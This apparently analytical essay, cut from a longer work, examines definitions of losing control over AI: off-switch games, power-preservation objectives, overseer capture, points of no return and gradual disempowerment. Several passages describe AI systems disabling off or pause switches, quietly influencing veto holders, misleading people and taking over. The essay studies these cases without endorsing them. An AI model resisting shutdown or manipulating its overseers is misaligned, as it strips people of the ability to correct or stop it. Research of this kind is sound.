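The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the most the robot can expect without her, by acting if U is positive on average and switching off otherwise. The difference is the option value of leaving the decision to her, where acting is worth U and not acting is worth 0. It is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

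With the numbers from the hand-over illustration, U is 100 with probability 0.7 and −150 with probability 0.3, so acting at once is worth 25 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, because she stops the action if it is bad. The difference is 45, the same as the option value of keeping control in that illustration.

The incentive to wait disappears if the robot is certain. If it is sure that U is 25, waiting and acting are both worth 25, and any chance that she will stop it by mistake makes waiting worse. Human error can also remove the incentive when the robot is unsure. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability m, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth

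70(1 − m) − 45m = 70 − 115m,

which is more than 25 only if m is below about 39%. If the robot puts the chance of a good outcome at 95%, it should wait only if she errs less than about 7% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They proved a general condition for robots whose beliefs follow a normal distribution, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

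Designers can't solve the problem by making robots as unsure as possible about what people want, because such robots would be useless. The model also treats the person's decision as the only source of information about U. If the robot had another way to learn U, it might disable the switch, learn U and then decide.

In this game, people's control is valuable only because it lets them correct the caretaker's mistakes, so the theorem gives no reason to keep control over a caretaker that makes none.

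### Measuring people's power

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent can still do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving AI systems the aim of increasing what people can do. The measure of one person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum covers the goals g that the person might have, and V(g) is the probability that they would achieve g if they tried. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1 bit, and someone with only one possible outcome has 0. The square makes reliable options count for more. A choice between two coin tosses, which allows four outcomes with a probability of one half each, also comes to 0 bits. The machine doesn't need to know what people want, because it tries to make many possible goals achievable.

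The machine adds up −2^(−W) across people and prefers a higher total. If one person's W drops from 1 bit to 0, their contribution falls from −0.5 to −1. A gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can't make up for this, because that person's contribution is already at least −0.5 and can't rise above 0. Heitzig and Potham present this as protection for a person's last choice between two things, but gains to several people can still outweigh the loss. Raising two others from 1 bit to 3 bits each would add 0.75, more than the 0.5 lost.

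In a minimal model with a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the machine asks twice for confirmation before obeying. It has an added reason to ask before irreversible actions, because delay leaves the person able to decide for longer. Heitzig and Potham also trained a robot on a small board where a locked door separated a person from the square they were trying to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

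Heitzig and Potham also found less welcome incentives. The machine might mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helps them coordinate. It would often disable a button for destroying it, and might disable even a pause button if it estimated that it was very useful to people. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call this behaviour undesirable, because its only purpose would be to increase people's total power as the formula measures it. But people would use a pause button to correct an error in the formula itself, and the formula can't measure the value of being able to do so.

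A related problem is that the measure counts everything people can achieve with the machine's help, so a population that could do nothing without the machine might still score very highly. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even acting to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason to preserve skills and institutions that work without it.

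In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) rebuilt the theory from explicit axioms, one of which is that adding an all-powerful person to a population doesn't change its combined power. They left practical tests to a companion paper.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that caring about people's welfare doesn't give a machine enough reason to preserve their control. The argument applies to a machine that treats its goal as settled and sees no chance that human intervention would correct a mistake. People's power to override such a machine can only lower the result it expects. A welfare goal gives the machine a reason not to harm people, but it could make an override less likely without harming anyone, perhaps by influencing the officials who hold the veto so that they formally keep it but never use it.

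The machine's goal covers everyone's welfare, but only a few people hold the veto, so if the goal simply adds up welfare, harm to these overseers counts for very little. On Clark's assumptions, this harm deters the machine only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that it would gain by capturing them. Suppose 1,000 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion. They are one eight-millionth of the population, so gaining even a millionth of the goal would outweigh the harm to them.

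Clark acknowledges that one of the ratios behind this result is assumed, and that researchers dispute whether real systems hold settled goals. The argument also does not apply if the machine would lose more than it gained by capturing the overseers. Clark agrees with the off-switch literature that a machine unsure of its goal can do better by deferring to people. Sharing the veto among more people would help, but on this argument a machine's doubt about its own judgement protects the veto more reliably than its concern for people's welfare does.

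### From one agent to a society

The size of a loss matters for societies too. In its present form, the irreversibility definition resembles the simple penalty that treated one vase like a hundred. Once steering capacity is below L and recovery is unlikely enough, a society counts as misaligned whether people have lost slightly more than they could spare or almost everything. A government using the definition would need a separate measure of how much people can no longer do. But the definition avoids the simple penalty's other fault, because it requires steering capacity to return without requiring the world to go back to exactly how it was.

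The baselines are harder to transfer. Suppose ten delivery robots from different companies are crossing the same room, and each will push the box into the corner if no other robot has done so. If any one robot did nothing, another would push the box a moment later. Each robot's penalty, measured against doing nothing, is therefore close to zero, yet the box ends up in the corner. Structural misalignment can arise in the same way. Penalising the damage would require comparing the outcome with one in which all ten robots held back, and no single company is in a position to do that.

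No one can list the possible states of a society. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond small boards. They suggest sampling representative states and giving more weight to those that people value most, with the weights learned from human feedback. In a society, people would disagree about the weights, and AI systems might influence the feedback.

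The largest difference is that the designers of the box test remain outside the board, where nothing the agent does can affect their judgement. People who correct a society live in it, so AI can affect theirs. Suppose that relying on AI raised their error rate in the off-switch example from 10% to 45%. Waiting for their decision would then be worth about 18 instead of 58.5, which is less than the 25 from acting without them. A machine would have a good reason to bypass them because machines like it had weakened their judgement. Penalties for closing off options would have to cover damage to people's skill and knowledge to prevent this.

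### The box, the switch and the managed veto

If the hidden score represents what the designers want, pushing the box into the corner is misaligned on the outcome definition. If L is the power to move the box again, pushing it into the corner is also misaligned on the current-control and irreversibility definitions, but pushing it to the right is not. If L were instead the power to restore the exact starting position, both routes would be misaligned on those two definitions, just as both were penalised under the simple penalty. L therefore has to be an ability that people have some reason to want.

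Suppose a robot disables its off switch because it correctly believes its action is good. The person gets what she wants from the action, so the robot is misaligned under the outcome definition only if she also wants to be able to stop it. If L requires that she can stop it, the robot is misaligned under the current-control definition as soon as it disables the switch. Under the irreversibility definition, it is misaligned only if she has little chance of finding another way to stop it within the period T and the cost limit.

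The definitions similarly disagree about Clark's captured overseers. If everyone is well off, the case doesn't count as misalignment under the outcome definition unless people want a working veto. It does count under the current-control definition if L requires such a veto. Under the irreversibility definition, it depends on how likely the overseers are to recover their independence, and the machine has a continuing reason to keep that unlikely. Estimates based on technologies that don't respond to people's efforts to regain control would therefore be too high.

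## The point of no return: irreversible for whom, and by what means?

When an AI system has a continuing reason to keep its overseers from regaining control, their last good chance to stop it may come long before they notice a problem. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) made a similar argument about the whole world. Many people who work on AI safety plan their careers around the year they expect AI to take over. Kokotajlo told them to plan around the point of no return, an earlier date after which people like them can no longer do much to make a disaster less likely.

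A takeover in the obvious sense means that AI systems firmly control the world politically and hold a monopoly on violence. The point of no return could come years before that, and even before milestones such as world output doubling in four years. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares this to climate change, where the effects are delayed and people can lose the chance to prevent a disaster well before it happens.

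### Too late before the takeover

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Once they deploy these systems, people will be able to oppose them only with another unaligned system. The AI takeover may take years, but nobody can prevent it any longer.

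Another scenario has no superhuman agent. Many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy, and their capabilities improve much faster than safety research. So much money depends on them that attempts to slow AI development fail politically. People who see the danger wish they had built a movement earlier, when there was less opposition.

In the last scenario, AI is good at little except persuasion. Factions with the most money and data use it to dominate public debate, which becomes so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risks seriously. Kokotajlo expected a less extreme outcome in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), with slow progress, improving defences and a moderate decline in people's collective ability to work out what is true.

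Each scenario damages a different part of society's capacity to steer. Persuasion tools stop people from noticing where society is heading, commercial interests stop them from deciding to change course, and the race between developers leaves no time to carry out a decision.

### The ball and the net

When LessWrong later invited readers to review its posts from 2020, one reviewer of *The date of AI Takeover* agreed that people have to intervene before a disaster, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world, arguing that it exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. The reviewer asked when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball, and answered that this depends on the net.

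A falling 1 kg ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. Suppose one net can stop a ball with up to 20 units and another can stop one with up to 50. The weaker net can stop the ball for about the first two seconds of its fall and the stronger for about the first five, so at three seconds it is too late for someone who has only the weaker net. The reviewer added that nobody could use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because the point depends on the net. For the same reason, a government can't first find out when a loss of control will become irreversible and then decide how much emergency capacity to keep.

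The reviewer also doubted that influence over AI runs out on any particular day, since people lost a little of it when OpenAI was founded and a little in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on alignment. A takeover would be a physical event that historians could date, but it would be surprising, and need explaining, if influence also ended on a single date. Kokotajlo had written that influence might be lost gradually over several years and that this might already be happening, but the reviewer thought he had treated this as an afterthought.

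Kokotajlo replied that the "we" in his essay meant a group, or even one person, with some influence now. He measures loss from the influence the group still has, so earlier losses don't count. The point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone. He offered to describe the single date as a toy model.

This deals with the historical examples, but it makes the date of the point of no return depend on when people ask. Suppose a group's influence halves every five years, and that losing most of it means falling to a tenth of the starting level. The point of no return is then about 17 years away. If the group asks again ten years later and measures from its reduced influence, the answer is still about 17 years. A group that kept doing this would never reach its point of no return, although after 50 years it would have about a thousandth of its original influence. Defining the point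 of no return by a fixed minimum level of steering capacity avoids this problem.

Kokotajlo uses "we" to mean the people trying to reduce AI risk. They could lose all their influence because everyone else heard their arguments and disagreed. That would be a point of no return for their campaign, but society could still change course if it later agreed with them.

### Four things to specify

Anyone who calls a loss of control irreversible therefore has to say who would reverse it, by what means, at what cost and by when. The irreversibility definition already includes a cost limit and a time period, but it doesn't specify who would reverse the loss or by what means.

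An invented example shows how much each of these matters. A country's payments run on AI systems that nobody there can direct any more. Three groups could try to regain control.

| Who acts, and how | Cost, as a share of one year's national income | Chance of success within 5 years | Chance of success within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, by returning to cash | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| The legislature, by funding a replacement | 2% | 3% | 85% |
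| The central bank, by shutting the systems down | 8% | 60% | 60% |

Suppose people call the loss irreversible when the chance of recovery is below 5%. If recovery must take no more than five years and cost no more than 5% of national income, the loss is irreversible, because the customers and the legislature together have at most a 4% chance. If recovery can take 20 years, the loss is reversible, because the legislature will probably succeed. It is also reversible within five years if the country will accept a cost of 8% of national income. For customers acting alone, the loss is irreversible under any of these limits.

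The means of regaining control have to be ones that people could realistically use. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion said that, in an extreme sense, it is never too late, because someone could always type the code of a friendly superintelligence. Nobody knows what to type, so this possibility adds almost nothing to the chance of recovery. Help from other AI systems is a harder case. If people could regain control only with such help, an estimate of their chances has to include the chance that those systems would cooperate.

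Existing definitions of losing control over AI leave much of this open. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that the definitions differ even on whether control can be regained. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily imply that a loss is irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report's phrase "no clear path" implies that recovery would be very hard or impossible. That report refers to systems outside "anyone's control", which makes clear who would have to regain control, but not at what cost or by when.

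### Impossible, too expensive or unwanted

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or because they trust AI. The decisions become so complex or opaque that intervening is "impractical or impossible". Impracticality and impossibility are different obstacles to intervening, and a lack of will is a third.

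Some changes are physically impossible to reverse, however much time or sacrifice is allowed. Extinction is the clearest example. Far more often, people could reverse a change but would suffer badly for it. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra estimates that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% if people had to give up all their machines. A country could physically switch off all its tractors at once, but its people would starve. Over several decades it might retrain enough farmers to manage without them, so a change that is irreversible this year may be reversible in the long run.

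Stix and colleagues separate losses by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They call minor, easily contained events deviations. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. A strict loss is maximally severe and permanent. None of these categories fits a loss that is mild but permanent, such as a comfortable life under AI managers whom nobody can ever dismiss. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study because it is so uncertain. They use economic impact to estimate both severity and persistence, so their chart can't show when a loss with less economic impact would last longer than one with more.

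Gabriel Alfour has proposed two points of no return that differ in what prevents recovery. At the hard point, AI systems can stop humanity from turning them off. At the soft point, people could still turn them off but won't, for instance because the economy or the armed forces depend on them. Alfour expects the soft point to come first and to be about as hard to recover from. In the discussion of *AI Timelines and Points of no return*, a reader objected that political will fluctuates, so its absence today doesn't rule out recovery. Alfour answered that he meant a degree of capture that leaves no independent will to govern.

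The irreversibility definition can accommodate both remarks. A government's refusal to act this year is weak evidence of what it will do over the next 20. But if AI companies fund every party and own the newspapers, the chance that it will act may be close to zero.

But people who understand their situation and prefer to leave AI systems running still have steering capacity, because they can change their minds. If only a few executives can turn the systems off, and they refuse although most people want them to, the majority lacks steering capacity unless it can overrule or replace the executives. The hardest case is a population whose wishes the AI systems have shaped. Chin and colleagues count an inability to set new goals as a way of losing control, even if people have the physical means to act. On that view, people who could turn the systems off but can no longer form an independent wish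 to do so have lost control.

### Warnings that come too late

People may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how to detect losses of control from public information, argues that such losses vary in severity and timing and that detection methods must vary with them. A method that detects only a single threshold would miss most of what happens before it.

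Delays in gathering evidence make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society has already lost steering capacity. Its chance of regaining that capacity within 20 years starts at 80% and halves every two years, reaching 5% in year 8. If evidence takes three years to collect, people learn of the 5% figure in year 11, when the chance is below 2%. To start a recovery in year 4, while the chance is still 20%, they would have to act on evidence from year 1, when the chance was about 57%.

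A society could therefore classify a loss as irreversible at 5% but raise the alarm at a much higher figure, here 57%. Many alarms at that level would be false, so the first response should require few resources and be easy to undo.

People may not be able to tell when they passed the point of no return, even in hindsight. If nobody tries to regain control, nobody learns whether an attempt would have worked, and if an attempt fails, a different method might have succeeded. Small trials can provide some evidence beforehand. For example, a tax office could work without its AI systems for a week to find out whether its staff can still do the job, although this would reveal little about whether anyone could overcome a system that resisted.

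### AI that needs no human labour

The point of no return is hard to observe, so a more visible event that indicates it would help. One candidate is AI self-sufficiency, which Cotra (2026) describes in *Self-sufficient AI*. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. Its robots would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings to house them. Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone to forecast because it is more concrete than "artificial general intelligence". It depends on deployment as well as ability, since AI systems that could run a power plant aren't self-sufficient while people still run all the plants.

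Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population is more likely than not within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with both of them, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. Lee points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still haven't. He also doubts that robots will soon match human hands in dexterity or durability, and he thinks much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra expects AI systems to learn such work through training or trial and error.

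Even if they agreed on the date, self-sufficiency would be a poor warning sign. Cotra herself says that AI systems might take over the world while still depending on people for physical tasks, and that nobody should wait for this milestone before adopting safety measures. She also expects a period when people can't tell whether AI systems have reached it, because a few humans will still be doing odd jobs and nobody will know how easily AI could replace them.

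Self-sufficiency is more useful as a sign that people have lost one means of recovery. As long as AI systems need human labour, people can stop them by refusing to work. Their power to do this depends on how many workers the systems need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions are necessary today, and she wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI system might need to bribe or coerce only a small group. A falling number would therefore give an earlier warning than waiting for it to reach zero.

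It would still miss people's dependence on the machines. In Cotra's farming example, people would lose most of their food without the machines, even though the machines are useless without people. Workers who could shut down an AI-run economy by striking might not dare to, because their own families would also go hungry. So a society can reach Alfour's soft point while its AI systems still need millions of people.

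### Classifying the scenarios

While the superhuman agent is confined, people may have everything they want, so the outcome definition doesn't yet apply. Suppose L is humanity's ability to stop other developers from deploying such agents. If a government could still order the developers to stop, neither the current-control definition nor the irreversibility definition applies, even though campaigners have run out of time to persuade the developers. If nobody could stop the developers, the current-control definition applies immediately. The irreversibility definition probably does too, because the agents would resist any later attempt to regain control.

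If weaker AI systems are spread through the economy, whether society has lost steering capacity depends on why people don't slow down. If a well-informed majority prefers the growth, society still has that capacity. If companies are blocking a change most people want, that capacity is lost, at least where L requires that a majority can get its way. Whether the loss is irreversible depends on how long the companies' hold on politics is likely to last.

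Persuasion tools could leave people satisfied with leaders who mislead them, and the outcome definition would then give no warning. The current-control definition applies once people can no longer judge where society is heading. But if defences improve as Kokotajlo expected, people have a fair chance of recovering their judgement, so the irreversibility definition doesn't apply.

Cotra's milestone doesn't correspond to any of the three definitions. People could direct a self-sufficient AI population and get what they want from it, in which case there would be no misalignment. Conversely, Lee can imagine AI running a whole society by giving people instructions through earpieces, at least a decade before robots can replace human workers. Those people still have steering capacity if they can agree to take the earpieces out. Otherwise, the current-control definition applies, and whether the irreversibility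 definition also applies depends on whether they are likely to learn to organise before the robots arrive.

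## Gradual disempowerment: many reversible steps, one lasting loss

A society can lose control permanently even if no AI system resists its attempts to regain control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence for good through ordinary decisions by firms, consumers and officials, most of which seem sensible at the time. Chin and colleagues describe the process as local, often rational delegations that accumulate and compound. If people could reverse nearly all of these delegations, the claim that the total loss is permanent needs a separate argument.

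### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think that today's economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting. These systems also need human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

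In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI may come to do nearly all mental work, including decisions about hiring and investment. People would then lose their wages, their power to strike, and much of their power as customers.

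Culture depends on people in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear when those communities lost out to others. If AI systems write, select and even consume much of a society's culture, an ideology could survive without human followers and do more harm to people than any before it.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments had reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and a motivated army. Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens. They don't need to tax them, so citizens take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Taxes on AI companies could put many more governments in this position. An oil-rich dictator still needs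 human police, who may refuse an order, but AI could replace them too.

### What would make the loss last

This explains how people could lose influence, but not why they couldn't regain it. A company that replaced its accountants with software could hire accountants again. The argument that the loss would be permanent depends on four further claims.

One reason the loss would last is that people no longer have the means to force a reversal once firms and states stop needing them. They may keep the right to vote, but a strike does little damage if machines do the work, and a government that doesn't depend on their taxes can ignore a tax revolt. Revolution has been the last resort, but AI surveillance could let a state predict unrest and stop it early.

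Human skills also take longer to rebuild than to lose. A person needs years to become an expert, but a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power. A tax office could therefore replace its inspectors in months but need a decade to train new ones.

Investment in people may stop even before AI can replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Students have little reason to study bookkeeping now if they expect AI to do it in ten years, and employers have little reason to train them. The resulting shortage of bookkeepers makes AI necessary, which helps fulfill the expectation.

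Finally, each system may weaken the others' ability to correct it. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read about the state. Giving voters more power would help control the government but also make it more vulnerable to whatever is manipulating the voters. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because repairing one system means relying more on another that is under the same pressure.

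*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a reason why governments might not notice in time. In its scenario, they keep turning to emergency relief for visibly collapsing industries, while people's influence over the economy declines slowly and gets no attention. Elections continue, but representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. The paper describes how such a decline could become locked in but offers no evidence that one has.

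Some of these four claims support permanence better than others. Lost skills and missing training delay recovery, but a country that wanted its accountants back could rebuild the profession within a generation. The loss of leverage and the weakening of other institutions are more serious because they make it less likely that anyone able to order the rebuilding would do so.

### How reversible steps add up

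Suppose that a society has handed 50 functions over to AI, from tax assessment to hospital scheduling, and that it can undo each hand-over with a probability of 98%. These numbers are invented. If the attempts are independent and people must undo all 50, the chance of success is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

Each hand-over looks safe, but people will probably fail to undo them all. To have a 95% chance of complete recovery, they would need about a 99.9% chance of undoing each one.

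The result depends heavily on how the steps are related and on how much people have to undo.

| Assumption | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent, and all 50 must succeed | 36% |
| One common cause decides whether all succeed or all fail | 98% |
| Each other hand-over still in place lowers the chance of undoing the next by 0.2 percentage points | 3% |
| Attempts are independent, and people can steer with any two hand-overs still in place | 92% |
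| Attempts are independent, and people can try a second time wherever they fail | 98% |

A common cause could be that all 50 functions run on one company's models. People would then recover everything if the company cooperates and nothing if it refuses. Complete recovery and total loss are both more likely than with independent attempts, where people who don't recover everything will usually lose only one or two functions. Chin and colleagues say that humanity's resilience has rested on having many parts that don't fail for the same reasons, and widespread use of a few AI models would weaken this protection.

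The 3% figure comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. The first hand-over to be reversed has about an 88% chance of being undone while the 49 others are in place, and the chance rises to 98% by the last. Someone who tested any one of them would find it fairly easy to reverse. But each hand-over can make others harder to undo. For example, people might need a working tax office to fund the courts, and independent courts to force the tax office to change.

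Undoing different hand-overs can also require the same experts. Suppose that undoing one takes four years and that the country has enough experts to work on five at a time. It could undo any one hand-over well within 20 years, but undoing all 50 would take 40 years.

The last two rows of the table show the best objection to the multiplication. A society can steer itself without recovering every function, and people who fail once can usually try again. Small risks therefore add up to a lasting loss only if most of the functions are essential, if a failed attempt makes the next one harder, or if each hand-over makes the others harder to reverse.

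### Views that entrench themselves

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI might entrench a society's beliefs without anyone intending it, though a small group could also use AI to do this deliberately. Language models learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, whose opinions later models learn. If users treat the model as an independent source, they count their own views twice.

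In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making observations of their own, which contain random errors, and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's stated beliefs. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The group becomes confident of a false answer, and never reaches the true one, when

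(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one AI system, weights just above 0.1 are enough. In simulations, the group approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1. A large population doesn't automatically meet the condition, because people tend to give less weight to the opinion of a larger group.

The false belief lasts forever only if the weights stay the same. In the same equations, if people later trust the AI less and the product falls below 1, their own observations gradually correct the belief. By a rough calculation, the false confidence built up over 100 rounds with the product at 1.1 takes about 90 rounds at 0.9 to fade. People can therefore recover, but recovery takes longer the later it starts, and people who are confident of a false belief see little reason to start.

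Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people. The simulated people started with opinions on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young, taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had read and summarised all their opinions. On every topic their views converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and because they all ran on one model, its biases may have caused the convergence.

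The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were, and focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion. If new models feed users' own views back to them, diversity should start falling faster when a new version replaces an old one.

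It did so at all three version changes the researchers could study. The overall trends were less consistent, since diversity fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not.

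Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Something else that changed at about the same time may have caused them. A less varied set of topics is also very different from a belief that people can't give up, and a single year of data can't show whether diversity would have recovered. The study provides some evidence that AI can narrow opinion without a ruler directing it, but almost none that the narrowing is permanent.

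*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people use language models, and suggests how individual cases could become a social problem. If teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values, but do so more cheaply than people working without AI, competition will spread that work through the economy. The paper treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than the disempowerment of a user in a single situation.

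### Whether anyone could still leave

The 98% in the example stands for something people could investigate: whether an institution can stop using an AI system and still do its job. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) calls this retained option value, the practical scope for changing course after committing resources. A hospital might modify its AI system, switch suppliers, return to a simpler process or drop the system while continuing to treat patients. Tran treats retained option value as a quality of institutions and doesn't calculate it, whereas economists' option value is an expected gain from learning.

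Tran says an alternative is feasible only for a particular decision, with given resources, an acceptable level of service and a time horizon. The definition of irreversibility needs its cost limit and period for the same reason.

One imaginary hospital has a committee with the power to suspend an AI system, but the hospital cannot treat patients safely without that system. Another could easily change suppliers, but nobody there has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. Neither hospital can correct a mistake, yet an inspector who checked only for a committee or only for another supplier would approve one of them.

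A contract that allows a hospital to leave is therefore weak evidence that it is able to. Moving a service between cloud providers may require rewriting software, transferring large amounts of data, replacing security systems and retraining staff. Tran gives more weight to a tested data transfer, a funded plan for continuing the service and staff who still have the necessary skills.

Tran's review covers 72 references and compares the United States, China and France. It also examines indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank on subjects such as research spending, broadband connections and AI policy. These indicators largely don't measure feasible exit, meaning a country's ability to do without its AI suppliers, and none of the national datasets measures it directly. A country could therefore improve on many of these indicators while losing that ability.

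Tran chose the references for their relevance, relied mostly on sources in English and didn't keep a full record of the search, so the review may have missed better measurements. Tran also warns that a lack of evidence for a capacity doesn't show that the capacity is absent. But without that evidence, neither Kulveit and colleagues nor their critics can cite national figures for how reversible today's hand-overs are.

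### Has anyone shown that the loss would be permanent?

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss both "effectively irreversible" and "global and permanent", but they list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. The loss would be permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense only if people had no means left of regaining influence. Kulveit and colleagues explain why those means would weaken, but not why they would disappear.

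A defender can answer that the irreversibility definition requires only a low chance of recovery, and the mechanisms do give reasons to expect that chance to fall. But it could fall from 90% to 60% and stay there, and the argument doesn't show whether it would go below 5%. The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the danger is one-tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Both sides are guessing, so the disagreement is a matter of judgement.

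Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario leaves out conflict. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the process may branch or reverse. They may react before powerful AI arrives because they expect it, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail.

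This is partly unfair to the original paper, which argues that AI would weaken several forces that now keep institutions in line. It also argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, which could keep people from noticing and coordinating. But Jedlička is right that the paper doesn't weigh these pressures against organised resistance. People who organise while firms still need their labour have far more leverage than people who wait. Resistance may still fail to restore control. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the possible social mechanisms, and a violent conflict over AI could leave humans with less influence than before.

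### Recoveries in the past

A more direct objection is that dictatorships have fallen and societies have given up ideologies that once seemed unshakeable. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies can change radically within years, but reply that even the worst systems of the past relied on people. This reliance left people some influence and meant that the systems collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.

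One of their own examples supports this reply. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after about two generations in which authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, partly because they needed capable citizens. A government that can get the same work from AI has less reason to educate people who might later remove it from power.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution and didn't recover it. The aristocrats owned a great deal, but the economy had come to depend on other people. The comparison suggests that owning shares in AI companies may not protect people's influence for long.

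Neither kind of example settles the question, because dictators still needed the populations that recovered from their rule, and the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who had their own reasons to limit it. Rentier states are a closer comparison, and researchers could ask whether their citizens recover lost political rights more slowly than citizens whose taxes fund the state. The result would still be only a partial guide, because every rentier state so far has depended on human officials and soldiers.

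### Could less human power be better?

A lasting loss of influence isn't always bad. Few people today want the landed aristocracy to regain its old power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could also be good, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and better decision-makers might even increase people's effective control over their situation. On this view, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

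Part of this is compatible with people keeping the ability to steer, since they can delegate to AI systems they can replace, and those systems may help them notice problems earlier. The disagreement is about handovers that people can't reverse, where the option-value argument for waiting applies.

The comparison with the aristocracy is also less reassuring than it looks. Most people approve of its decline because they, or people like them, gained from it. In gradual disempowerment, nearly all of humanity would lose power, as the aristocrats did. Someone who thinks AI systems' interests matter morally may still judge the result good, but that judgement depends on whether those systems have interests and on what they do with their power.

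Another question in the blog post is why people couldn't respond to each problem as it emerges. They probably could for some problems. But in a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If that happened, the clearest warning would come when people had little economic leverage left. Waiting for problems to appear is therefore a worse plan for a whole labour market than for a hospital with a tested fallback.

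### Rich people who no longer direct the economy

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get necessities, from relative disempowerment, in which they remain wealthy but lose their share of influence. Relative disempowerment could look like success. Suppose an economy grows to 30 times its size while the share of spending that people direct falls from 70% to 7%. People would spend three times as much as before, but AI systems would direct the other 93%. Most of that might go into computing facilities and calculations that serve no human purpose.

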